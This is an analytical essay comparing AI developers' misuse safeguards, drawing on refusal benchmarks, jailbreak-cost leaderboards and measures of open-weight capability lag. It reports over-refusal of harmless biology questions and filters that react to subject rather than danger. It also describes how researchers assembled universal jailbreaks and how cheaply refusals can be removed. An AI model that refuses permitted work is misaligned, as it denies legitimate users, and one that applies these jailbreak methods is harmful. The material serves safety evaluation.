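# Capability differences as an explanation for uneven AI misuse safeguards

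## The argument and what it predicts

Misuse safeguards are measures AI developers take to stop users from getting dangerous help from a model. A developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter the model's inputs and outputs, monitor accounts for suspicious patterns, or restrict who gets access. The harms at issue here are catastrophic: chemical and biological weapons, and serious cyberattacks.

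Safeguards vary widely between models. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on the institute's attempts to break the safeguards of leading models, some recent systems can be broken with basic, publicly available techniques, while others take specialists many hours. The incentive explanation is that nothing makes developers pay for safeguards, so each spends what it likes. The rival proportionality argument is that models less capable than the leading ones add little to the danger, so their developers can reasonably protect them less. If the proportionality argument is right, much of the unevenness is harmless, and a policy of holding every developer to the same standard would cost money and block legitimate users for little gain.

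### Safeguards, uplift and thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, groups safeguards against biological misuse by what they do. Some limit the model's knowledge, for instance by excluding weapons-related documents from its training data. Refusal training leaves that knowledge in place but changes how the model responds to dangerous requests. Classifiers, which are models that score each exchange for danger, detect misuse as it happens, and account monitoring looks for patterns over a longer period. Access controls include identity checks, staged releases and blocks on users in sanctioned countries.

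A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to produce answers its developer forbids, and a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. Models therefore differ in their robustness, meaning how hard an attacker has to work. Jailbreaking one leading system took ten minutes of an expert's time, while another released six months later took over seven hours.

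The frontier is the set of most capable models available at a given date, so a model can start there and fall behind without changing. Many of the models behind the frontier are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their weights and run them on their own hardware. The developer can filter and monitor use only while it hosts the model, and a user who has the weights can cheaply train the model to stop refusing requests. The developer also cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded.

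Uplift is how much a model raises a malicious person's chance of success over a stated baseline, meaning the tools that person is assumed to have without the model. The UK AI Security Institute reports that non-experts who used frontier models to write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), compared with a group that had only the internet. A feasible protocol is still some way from a weapon, and the figure doesn't measure how much a second model of the same quality would add once the first is available.

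That further quantity is marginal uplift, the uplift over everything the person could already get, including other models. In an invented example, a would-be attacker has a 2% chance of success with a search engine, 5% with the best unprotected model already in circulation, and 6% with a new model. The new model's uplift is four percentage points over the search engine, but its marginal uplift is one point. Both figures are correct, and a developer that quotes only one has chosen a baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several baselines in use, including human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the developer's own previous model and a competitor's model.

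A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a developer says stronger safeguards become necessary. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, developers usually test whether a model is approaching a threshold and, if it is, tighten both the security of the weights and the protections around deployment. OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology covers models that could give "meaningful assistance to novice actors with basic relevant training" (quoted in Jackson, 2025, *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Bad Actors Create Bioweapons*). Developers sometimes apply stronger safeguards before they know whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter protections while it was still working out whether the model required them. In a precautionary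 designation like this, the developer treats the model as having crossed the threshold because it cannot rule that out.

### The proportionality argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Safeguards cost money and make a model less useful.
2. The benefit of a safeguard depends on the uplift it blocks.
3. A model below the frontier gives little marginal uplift, since a malicious person can get as much or more elsewhere.
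4. Lighter safeguards on such a model are therefore reasonable.

The first premise is easy to accept. The Frontier Model Forum notes that filters may block many legitimate scientific queries and that classifiers slow down responses. Identity checks put off users who have good reasons to stay anonymous. Removing dangerous material from the training data also hinders legitimate research, because some of the information useful for modifying a pathogen is also useful for developing a vaccine.

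Developers' own policies rely heavily on the second premise. In a separate report on thresholds, the Frontier Model Forum writes that safety frameworks are most valuable where a model is "not merely a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". Williams and colleagues collect similar clauses. Microsoft considers what a model adds to currently available tools, including open-weight models. Meta's 2025 framework went further, counting a model as critical only if the catastrophe would not happen without that particular model.

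Tse, Galeev and colleagues state this conclusion explicitly in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a joint product of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. The framework scales precautions to a release's position relative to the closed-source frontier. Releases that exceed the frontier call for the most intensive testing, outside audit and continuous monitoring. Those at parity need standardised evaluation, and those well below it warrant only "lighter-touch measures", such as simplified evaluation and industry self-governance. Other developers have reasoned this way about particular models. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) justifies releasing a coding model's weights on the ground that the model poses no additional frontier risk, and Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes a similar argument about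 Beam.

The third premise is the weak one, because a model can be below the frontier and still provide more than a little marginal uplift. A malicious person gains nothing from a frontier model whose safeguards hold, so a release should be compared with the strongest model that will actually give that person dangerous help. Suppose the frontier models are well protected and the best unprotected model is a year behind them. A new unprotected model six months behind the frontier would still give attackers six months of progress they did not have. Measuring a release against the closed frontier alone would miss this, although Tse and colleagues also ask developers to check a release against capabilities that are already cheap and accessible.

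Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* uses the better baseline, which is the risk already posed by existing open-weight models. The company describes its Inkling models as short of the frontier and asked whether releasing them would add materially to that risk. It also fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests, to see what the models could do without their refusals, and concluded that they offered no new uplift. It calls such a finding "important but not sufficient", because a model that extends no dangerous capability could still make one easier to use. The company expects to change its approach as its models near the frontier.

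A model with weak safeguards may add to the risk of misuse even if an equally capable model is already unprotected. Williams and colleagues set out three conditions that must hold for a company to lower its protection to a competitor's level without raising that risk: bad actors must know about the other model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both together. The researchers consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold, since models with different strengths can complement one another. A famous model with weak safeguards might well attract people who would never have found an obscure equivalent.

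Tse and colleagues, who are otherwise sympathetic to the argument, add two qualifications. The first is that small increases in risk from successive releases can compound, even when each looks acceptable alone. The second is that an open-weight model should count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, because its developer can't restrict who uses it.

### The incentive explanation

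Put in the same form, the rival account runs as follows.

1. A developer bears the full cost of its safeguards, in money, staff time and lost usefulness.
2. The harm from misuse falls mostly on outsiders, and neither law nor customers reliably make the developer answer for it.
3. Rivals that skip the work can release sooner and turn away fewer users, which puts careful developers at a disadvantage.
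4. The protection on a model therefore depends on what its developer chooses to spend, more than on what the model can do.

The two accounts share their first premise, but one explains low spending by a low benefit to the world and the other by a low benefit to the developer.

Williams and colleagues found no stated worry about competitive disadvantage in the safety frameworks they examined, but they think companies may well have it, because the work is costly and slow. They also list incentives to invest in safety. A reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, and protect a company after an incident. Early investment can put it ahead of regulation. These rewards are presumably worth more to a company that sells to banks and governments than to one that gives its model weights away, so the incentive explanation requires the pressures on developers to be weak or uneven, but does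 not require every developer to neglect safeguards.

The most direct support comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which attributes the differences between systems mainly to how much effort and resource each company puts into its defences and which systems it chooses to give the best ones. This is good evidence about the immediate cause, but it does not show why the effort differs. A developer might put little into defences because nobody makes it do more, or because it has tested its model and found few capabilities that need safeguards.

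### Where the predictions differ

If differences in capability explain why safeguards are uneven, equally capable models should have equally strong safeguards. Capability has to be measured in the dangerous domain, because a model can be excellent at coding and poor at virology. The comparison also has to separate hosted from open-weight models, because the same effort provides much less protection once the weights are public.

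If capability differences explain uneven safeguards, each developer should also protect its stronger models more than its weaker ones. Comparing one developer's models at a given moment is useful because many of the pressures on the company, such as the law it operates under and the money it has, are the same for all of them. The comparison is imperfect because flagship models get more press and outside testing, so a developer that cared only about its reputation would also protect them best.

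Finally, developers should strengthen safeguards when their models reach a given level of danger. OpenAI's handling of ChatGPT agent fits this prediction. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) reported that the company was treating the model as "High" in biology and chemistry and taking precautions. The harder test is whether less advanced developers do the same when their models reach that level. The UK AI Security Institute, citing outside data, put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, so it should be possible to check this soon.

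The prediction depends on the baseline used to measure a model's danger. If the baseline is a world without AI, release order doesn't affect how dangerous a model is, so a later model warrants the same safeguards as it would have if released first. If the baseline is what is already in circulation, a later model warrants fewer safeguards if someone has already released an equally capable model without any. The baseline has to be fixed before seeing the data, because a defender of proportionality who could choose it afterward could accommodate almost any result.

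The incentive explanation predicts that developers with equally capable models will have different safeguards, and that these differences will persist across each company's successive models. It also predicts that safeguards will change in response to pressures such as a new law or a rival's release, even when the model's capabilities stay the same. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the ailabwatch blog, gives an early illustration. It reviews companies that no longer rely on the claim that their best models are too weak to help with biological weapons. It judges the protections against misuse adequate at some of these companies, provided the protections are actually turned on, and "opaque and dubious" at others. This is one observer's judgement, not a measurement, but the variation is the kind the incentive explanation predicts.

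A correlation between capability and robustness would not settle whether capability differences explain uneven safeguards. More capable models might resist attack better without any decision by the developer, although the UK AI Security Institute has not seen strong evidence of this. Money is another confounder, because a company that can afford to train a frontier model can also afford a safeguards team.

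Both explanations can be partly true. Most simply, capability could account for the gap between a small model and a flagship, and incentives for the gap between two flagships. The two can also interact. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided that OpenAI announces the change, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Williams and colleagues warn that this sort of reasoning lets the least responsible developer set the baseline for everyone. If one company releases an unprotected model because nothing stops it, every other developer of a similar model can say, perhaps truthfully, that its own adds little risk. The proportionality argument is then sound for each of them because weak incentives allowed the first release.

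An analyst first measures how strong each model's safeguards are and how capable each model is. The analyst then estimates each model's marginal uplift over a stated baseline and compares the thresholds at which developers say they will act. From these results, the analyst can estimate how much differences in capability explain the variation in safeguards, and judge whether a particular model's lighter safeguards are proportionate or negligent.

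## Measuring how much safeguards differ

Researchers measure safeguards in three main ways. The simplest is the refusal rate, which is the share of dangerous requests, asked plainly, that a model declines. The other two measure robustness by how much money or how many hours of an expert's time it takes to find a universal jailbreak. All three show large differences between models, but they rank the models differently, so a claim that one developer's safeguards are weaker than another's depends on which measure is used.

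### Refusal rates

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a test that the biosecurity organisation SecureBio released in July 2026, measures AI models' refusals of biology questions. It put 542 questions to 52 models from 10 developers. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the questions by hand, and reviewers had to reach consensus on each one before it was included.

The questions fall into three groups. The most dangerous group has 249 questions, on topics such as evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, and the researchers think models should refuse to answer these for general users. Another 149 concern dual-use research, which has legitimate purposes but could help an attacker. Models should refuse to answer these for the general public but could answer them for verified scientists. The last 144 are harmless, though many deliberately touch on sensitive subjects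 such as virology or the history of biological weapons. The refusal score is based on the 398 questions in the first two groups, and a separate score for answering is based on the harmless ones.

The team put each question to each model ten times, each time in a single message, without tools and without trying to get around the safeguards. Exchanges blocked by the developer's filter counted as refusals. For the rest, three small AI models voted on whether the response contained the substance of the requested information. An answer with warnings still counted as an answer, but a vague or generic reply counted as a refusal. All three graders agreed about 96% of the time.

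Refusal scores ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight Chinese model, to 96.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Eight Claude models scored above 90%. Scores declined gradually below that. Most of OpenAI's and xAI's larger reasoning models scored between 65% and 80%, and models from the French company Mistral scored around 10%. The highest score for an open-weight model was 47.1%, for OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B.

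A person who can choose among models will be refused much less often than the average across models suggests. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 questions in most runs, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. All 52 models consistently refused the remaining ten.

BioTIER records whether a model substantively answered a request, not whether the answer was accurate or would have helped anyone. A weak model that gives a flawed laboratory procedure gets the same mark as a strong one that gives a working procedure. Marshall and colleagues therefore treat the score as an upper limit on how much dangerous information a user could get by asking. Defenders of the proportionality argument can reply that a lax model's answers are too poor to be dangerous. BioTIER can't settle whether that is true, because it measures a developer's refusal policy separately from the model's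 ability.

The score also combines two kinds of failure. A model that refused every question in the most dangerous group and answered every dual-use question would score about 63%, and so would a model that answered more than a third of the questions in each group. The first model's developer may have decided to trust working scientists, while the second model has unreliable safeguards. An average can also hide a gap in a single theme. On one set of twelve questions, whose theme the researchers keep anonymous, most models answered everything, and even Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered half.

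A refusal score means little without the answer rate on harmless questions, since a model that refused everything would score 100%. Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions. The exceptions were mainly Anthropic's strictest models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 (76.3%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (78.7%). Most of their mistaken refusals concerned subjects close to the dangerous ones. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, a plain-language summary of the work, attributes these refusals to poor judgement at the boundary and argues that defining dangerous knowledge more clearly could reduce them. The model with the highest refusal score therefore also placed a real burden on legitimate users, as the proportionality argument assumes.

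Other tests show how much a refusal rate depends on the questions. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) argue in *RefusalBench* that refusal rates rank leading models incorrectly on biological research prompts. The conference abstract, also titled *RefusalBench* (Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic), describes a benchmark with 47 sets of three prompts. The prompts in each set have the same framing and differ only in their level of biological risk. Another 15 prompts test whether a model refuses requests that it plainly should.

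Nine models refused at least 95% of the plainly dangerous prompts, so a simple refusal rate would rank them as near equals. On harmless prompts, however, the project page, Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*, reports refusals ranging from 3% for xAI's Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The benchmark's preferred score subtracts the refusal rate on harmless prompts from the rate on dangerous ones:

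J = (dangerous prompts refused) − (harmless prompts refused)

Grok 4.20 has a J of at least 0.92, and Kimi K2.6 has a J of at most 0.09. A J near zero means the model hardly distinguishes between the two kinds of request.

BioTIER reports a very different result for Kimi K2.6, which refused fewer than 30% of the dangerous questions and answered nearly all the harmless ones. Both results could be right, because the two teams used different prompts and may have accessed the model through different services. Refusal rates from different tests therefore can't be compared directly.

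Refusal rates also change when the danger is harder to see. BioSecBench-Refusal (Wintermute et al., 2026) tests AI agents on 46 research tasks that conceal a biological hazard and 61 routine tasks adapted from published work. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 1% to 62% on the hazardous tasks and from 7% to 74% on the routine ones. Many combinations refused routine tasks at least as often as hazardous ones. The developer's filters triggered most refusals before the model began reasoning about the task, which suggests that the filters often reacted more to a request's subject than to its danger.

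### The cost of a jailbreak

A malicious person who gets a refusal can rephrase the request or try a known attack. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, estimated what such an attempt would cost. It tested the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI between the end of June and mid-July 2026, using 360 harmful requests divided equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives and cyber misuse. Half were technical requests that would be dangerous whatever the user's reason for asking, and half had an openly harmful purpose.

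The team built 1,500 attacks, mostly from components that were already public. A program combined the components at random for 1,000 of them, and an experienced red-teamer, someone who tests defences by attacking them, chose the combinations for the other 500. The team first tried each attack on a small sample of requests and dropped those that failed on more than half. It eventually tested the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in a domain, and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of them.

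| Model | Random attacks that became universal jailbreaks (of 1,000) | Expert-chosen attacks that did (of 500) | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | above $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | above $14,000, if one exists |

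Each attack in the table worked in at least one of the five domains. Expert guidance greatly raised the success rate, but mostly against weak points that random search had already found.

The costs in the last column are averages, which divide what the team spent by the number of jailbreaks it found. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak and would stop there. Many of the successful attacks may also be variations on one idea, in which case they are harder to find than the count suggests. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, roughly as follows:

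cost ≈ price per attempt × attacks tried before one succeeds × attempts per attack

An attacker tries more attacks if the successful ones closely resemble each other. Running a quick screen on each attack before testing it thoroughly reduces the number of attempts per attack.

By this second method, finding a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs $102 to $206 in the domains where one was found, and finding one for Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $307 to $581. FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, compared with $206 by the second method, presumably because it reports the simple average. The dollar amounts are therefore rough, but the models' ranking stayed the same when the researchers varied the assumptions behind the second estimate.

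The $14,000 figure is a lower bound rather than a measured price. If none of 1,000 random attacks succeeds, one can be 95% confident that no more than about 3 in 1,000 attacks from the same pool would. The bound is the cost of finding a successful attack at that rate. It depends on the number of attacks tested as well as on the model, so a longer run of failures would have raised it. It also can't show whether Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol differ. FAR.AI's summary that costs vary "over a hundredfold" compares a measured price with a lower bound, so the true gap for this kind of attacker could be much larger.

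The gap doesn't appear in biology, where the team found no universal jailbreak for any of the four flagships. All the low prices come from the other domains. The expert-chosen attacks had produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology against Grok 4.3, an earlier xAI model. Grok 4.5 yielded none there but did about as badly as Grok 4.3, or worse, in the other domains. An analyst who looked only at biology would conclude that the four developers had similar protection and miss the very large difference in chemical weapons.

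One likely reason is that developers concentrate their filters on biology. When the team sent Gemini 3.1 Pro its requests without any attack, filters outside the model blocked at least 97% of the biological requests and at most 3% of those in any other domain. The UK AI Security Institute also notes that some monitoring systems cover only one category of misuse, and it usually found jailbreaks more easily outside biology. Filters that act before the model responds don't fully explain the difference, because those on GPT-5.6 Sol also blocked few chemical requests sent without an attack, yet no chemical attack became a universal jailbreak against it.

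The biology finding is also less certain than it looks. A response counted as a success only if three automated graders agreed that it complied with the request, addressed it and contained enough of the harmful content. In a sample of 600 responses, the graders wrongly counted only 2.3% of failures as successes, but they missed 23.6% of real successes, and 33% in biology. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every biological request would be recorded as working on about two thirds of them, below the 75% bar. Ten biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 cleared the bar, so the misses aren't spread that evenly, but other attacks that should have cleared it may have been missed. Like BioTIER, FAR.AI's test also didn't check whether the harmful content was correct.

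FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which use a model's responses to improve the next attempt. These cost more to run but can work against defences that resist fixed attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood a large set of accessible attacks, but a skilled and patient attacker might still get through. FAR.AI therefore proposes resistance to the accessible attacks only as a minimum bar for frontier models. The prices cover only the fees for using the model, for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. Someone who had to build the tools, or whose account the developer kept closing, would pay more.

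### Expert time

The time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak captures some of what FAR.AI left out, because a person learns from each failure and can invent new attacks. The UK AI Security Institute reported times of ten minutes and seven hours, both from tests of biological misuse. In the shorter test, the expert only had to find and apply a weakness that was already public, while the longer one required a new attack, which the institute expects would take a novice far longer. The roughly 40-fold difference in time therefore also reflects a difference in the skill an attacker needs.

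The institute also requires a successful jailbreak to extract forbidden information with an accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards. This standard reflects real danger more closely than a count of answered questions, although the institute cautions that compliance alone doesn't show whether a novice could use the information.

The institute's finding that it could break every system it tested is compatible with FAR.AI's failure to break two. The institute's report covers models released up to October 2025, before either of those two was released, and its experts could adapt their attacks. A model can resist 1,500 prepared attacks and still be broken after days of specialist work.

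However, expert time is a poor basis for ranking developers. The institute doesn't name the two systems it compared, so outsiders can't match them to a BioTIER score or a FAR.AI price. The result also depends on who does the testing and which weaknesses are already public. The system that experts broke in ten minutes might have taken hours if nobody had published its weakness. Experts are also expensive, so it's hard to repeat the exercise across the dozens of models that a refusal test can cover.

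### How the measure changes the ranking

FAR.AI's data provide the cleanest comparison between refusal and robustness. Before attacking the four flagship models, the team sent all 360 requests plainly, ten times each, and counted a model as complying if any of the ten responses gave real help. Claude Fable 5 complied with none of the requests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro with one each, and Grok 4.5 with 15, so every model declined at least about 96% of them. Although GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on the plain requests, the team found 249 universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both parts of the test used the same models, requests and graders, so differences in the questions can't explain the result.

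Two developers can rank in one order on BioTIER, which measures refusals, and in the opposite order in FAR.AI's tests, which measure robustness to jailbreaks. In May, xAI's Grok 4.20 refused 80.2% of BioTIER's dangerous questions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 67.2%. Both scores had fallen when SecureBio repeated the test on 2 July, but Grok 4.20 was still ahead, at 68.0% against 52.3%. That same week, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in any domain but found ten for Grok 4.3 in biology alone.

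FAR.AI didn't test Grok 4.20 itself, so this comparison relies on a related model, but Gemini 3.1 Pro appears in both tests. It refused 73.5% of BioTIER's dangerous questions on 2 July, a much larger share than GPT-5.5 did, yet FAR.AI broke its safeguards in four of five domains. The exception was biology, the only domain BioTIER covers, so part of the reversal may come from comparing a biological test with a broader one.

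A model can have a high refusal rate but low robustness because the two depend on different work by the developer. Refusing a plain request requires the model to recognise the subject and be trained to decline it, whereas withstanding an attack requires safeguards that recognise the same request in forms the developer may not have anticipated. A low refusal rate can also be a deliberate choice. GPT-5.5 may have answered many of BioTIER's dual-use questions because OpenAI permits them, while its defences strongly resisted attempts to obtain answers that OpenAI forbids.

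The date of a test can matter as much as the measure. In August, the security company F5 (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, in line with FAR.AI. A later version of the ranking, F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, places the newer Grok 4.7 third for security, ahead of Claude Opus 5. LatchBio, a company that tests refusals on disguised biological tasks, found that the latest version of Grok 4.6 did better than any other model it had tested, and much better than earlier versions of Grok 4.6. Neither company measures the cost of a universal jailbreak, so these results don't overturn FAR.AI's, but they suggest that xAI has improved its safeguards since July and that July's ranking of the developers isn't settled.

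Robustness, where available, is a more relevant measure than the refusal rate for testing the proportionality argument, because the argument concerns people who intend serious harm and will not stop at the first refusal. Comparisons should also stay within one domain and one test, and use results from about the same date. Only a handful of models have results that meet these conditions, and all of them are hosted by their developers. Much of the argument depends on open-weight models, for which the best broad evidence is still the refusal rate. That rate overstates how well they are safeguarded, because their refusals are easy to remove.

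None of the three measures accounts for safeguards that act on the user instead of the answer. Identity checks or account monitoring may stop an attacker the model would have helped, but BioTIER would still count each answer as a failure, and FAR.AI would still report a low price. A developer with a poor score could therefore have better protection than the score suggests, but it would have to show that those checks exist and work.

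## Measuring how far a model is behind

Whether a model counts as "behind the frontier" depends on the test. A general index averages over many skills, while a domain test covers only the area where the harm would occur, such as virology or hacking. Testers can also run the model as released or first remove its refusals. Evaluating the proportionality argument requires domain tests with refusals removed, because the argument is about what a determined attacker could get from the model. Most published estimates of the lag don't meet both conditions.

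### General indexes

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. The index covers dozens of models from most major developers and puts models released years apart on one scale. The original GPT-4 scores 126, and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scores 158.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, builds a similar scale and sets out the mathematics in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

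pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together, so it can compare models that took partly different tests.

The formula gives each model a single capability score, so a model with a higher score should do better on every task. In practice, it can do worse on some. CAISI fits a separate scale for cyber tasks but not for biology.

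Easy benchmarks also hide gaps between models. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 98.6% on one of CAISI's mathematics tests, against 100% for GPT-5.5. On a test of building working attacks from known software flaws, it scored 21.4%, against 40.7% for GPT-5.5. A developer could quote the mathematics result to make its model look advanced, or the attack result to make it look harmless.

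Developers may also train on material that resembles public benchmarks. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Claude Opus 4.6 on a private software test that CAISI had written. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public with private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. The post also says that testers often run open models through outside hosting services, which may serve a degraded version and make the gap look too large. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published scores.

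### Tests in the dangerous domain

For biology, Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* compares the three public benchmarks that developers most often report. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, many of which resemble science quiz questions. LAB-Bench tests general laboratory work. In one part, the model must find errors planted in published protocols, although a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. In the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), models troubleshoot difficult virology experiments, often from images, which tests practical knowledge that is hard to find online. Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on VCT questions in their own specialties.

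Epoch considers VCT substantially more informative about real risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench. Leading models were also close to the maximum score on WMDP and LAB-Bench by the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, so neither benchmark could distinguish one strong model from another.

A low score on any of these tests is easier to interpret than a high one. Epoch regards a poor result as a good sign that a model adds little to the risk, but a model with an excellent result might still be unable to guide a novice through real laboratory work. This should suit defenders of the proportionality argument, who need only a low score, and a developer with a weak model could easily support its case by publishing a poor VCT result. Yet when Epoch reviewed eight developers in 2025, it found no public information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run any biological risk tests.

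Comparing models with human experts gives a baseline that doesn't change when a better model comes out. The UK AI Security Institute gave more than 280 open-ended biology questions to models and to people with doctorates or equivalent experience. The experts averaged 38%. Models first beat them at the beginning of 2024, and by late 2025 the best model scored about 60% higher than they did. A model well over a year behind the late-2025 frontier could therefore still have matched the experts on this test.

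For cyber, the institute uses both short tasks and simulated networks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports results on 70 tasks that each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. The easiest suit a technically minded beginner, and the hardest usually require a decade of experience. The simulated networks, called cyber ranges, test whether a model can complete an attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Ranges are closer to a real attack than the short tasks are, but these have no active defenders. A model that stalls in one may lack either the hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan.

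### Current estimates of the lag

Epoch AI's figure from May 2026 is the broadest. Since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on the ECI. Epoch AI had earlier estimated three months. In October, it added a result from a cyber version of the index to its *Open-weight models* page. The leading open-weight model on that version was Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3.

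| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index (May 2026) | Average of the leaders since January | Varies | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall (July 2026) | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, cyber (July 2026) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, short cyber tasks (July 2026) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
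| UK AI Security Institute, cyber ranges (July 2026) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index (October 2026) | GLM-5.3 | Closed frontier of the time | 6–7 months |

The two government bodies used different cyber tests but both matched GLM-5.2 to the same closed model, so the four-month figure for short tasks is fairly reliable. The institute treats its range result as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks.

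It is less clear whether the lag is shrinking. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so by its own tests the gap had narrowed. However, it warned that the new result didn't predict whether open models would soon match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that had made unusually large advances in cyber in April 2026. Epoch's October figure suggests that open models hadn't matched them, because six or seven months before GLM-5.3's August release is early 2026, before those advances.

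These lags also assume that both models get the same amount of computation, whereas an attacker may be limited by money. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on a cyber range cost the institute about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far on the range, but on short tasks, where the two models performed about equally well, an attacker could afford many more attempts with it.

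The evidence on biology is thinner. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, evaluated GLM-5.2 on cyber and biology tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI found the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and that the model refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks.

Steph Guerra, who leads AI and biotechnology research at the research organisation RAND, reported similar results from a 2026 study in which her team tested several open-weight models. She said that their capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models and that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. Guerra gave no scores or model names, so we can't estimate a lag in months from her account. Both findings still count against the idea that open-weight models have caught up in coding while remaining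 far behind in biology.

### Why months and points disagree

On Epoch's trend, the frontier has recently risen by about 14 to 15 ECI points a year. A four-month lag should therefore correspond to a gap of about five points:

4/12 × 14 ≈ 4.7 and 4/12 × 15 = 5.0

Epoch AI measured an average gap of eight points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

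The lag in months is the time between a closed model first reaching a capability level and the release of an open model that matches it. The gap in points is the difference in score between that open model and the best closed model now available. The two figures can disagree because the frontier rises in jumps rather than steadily. A jump that comes after the matching closed model widens the gap in points without changing the lag.

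Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro was already about six points ahead, at 157.7. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, and the gap grew to almost eight points while the lag stayed at five months. A short lag can come with a large gap on other indexes too. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older but was nine points below the leader, Claude Fable 5.

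The figure in months is useful for questions about preparation, such as how long defenders have to fix software before attackers can download comparable capabilities. The figure in points better describes how much weaker the open model is today. A developer that wants to justify light safeguards can quote whichever sounds larger, so a claim about how far a model is behind the frontier should include both.

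### Relative and absolute position

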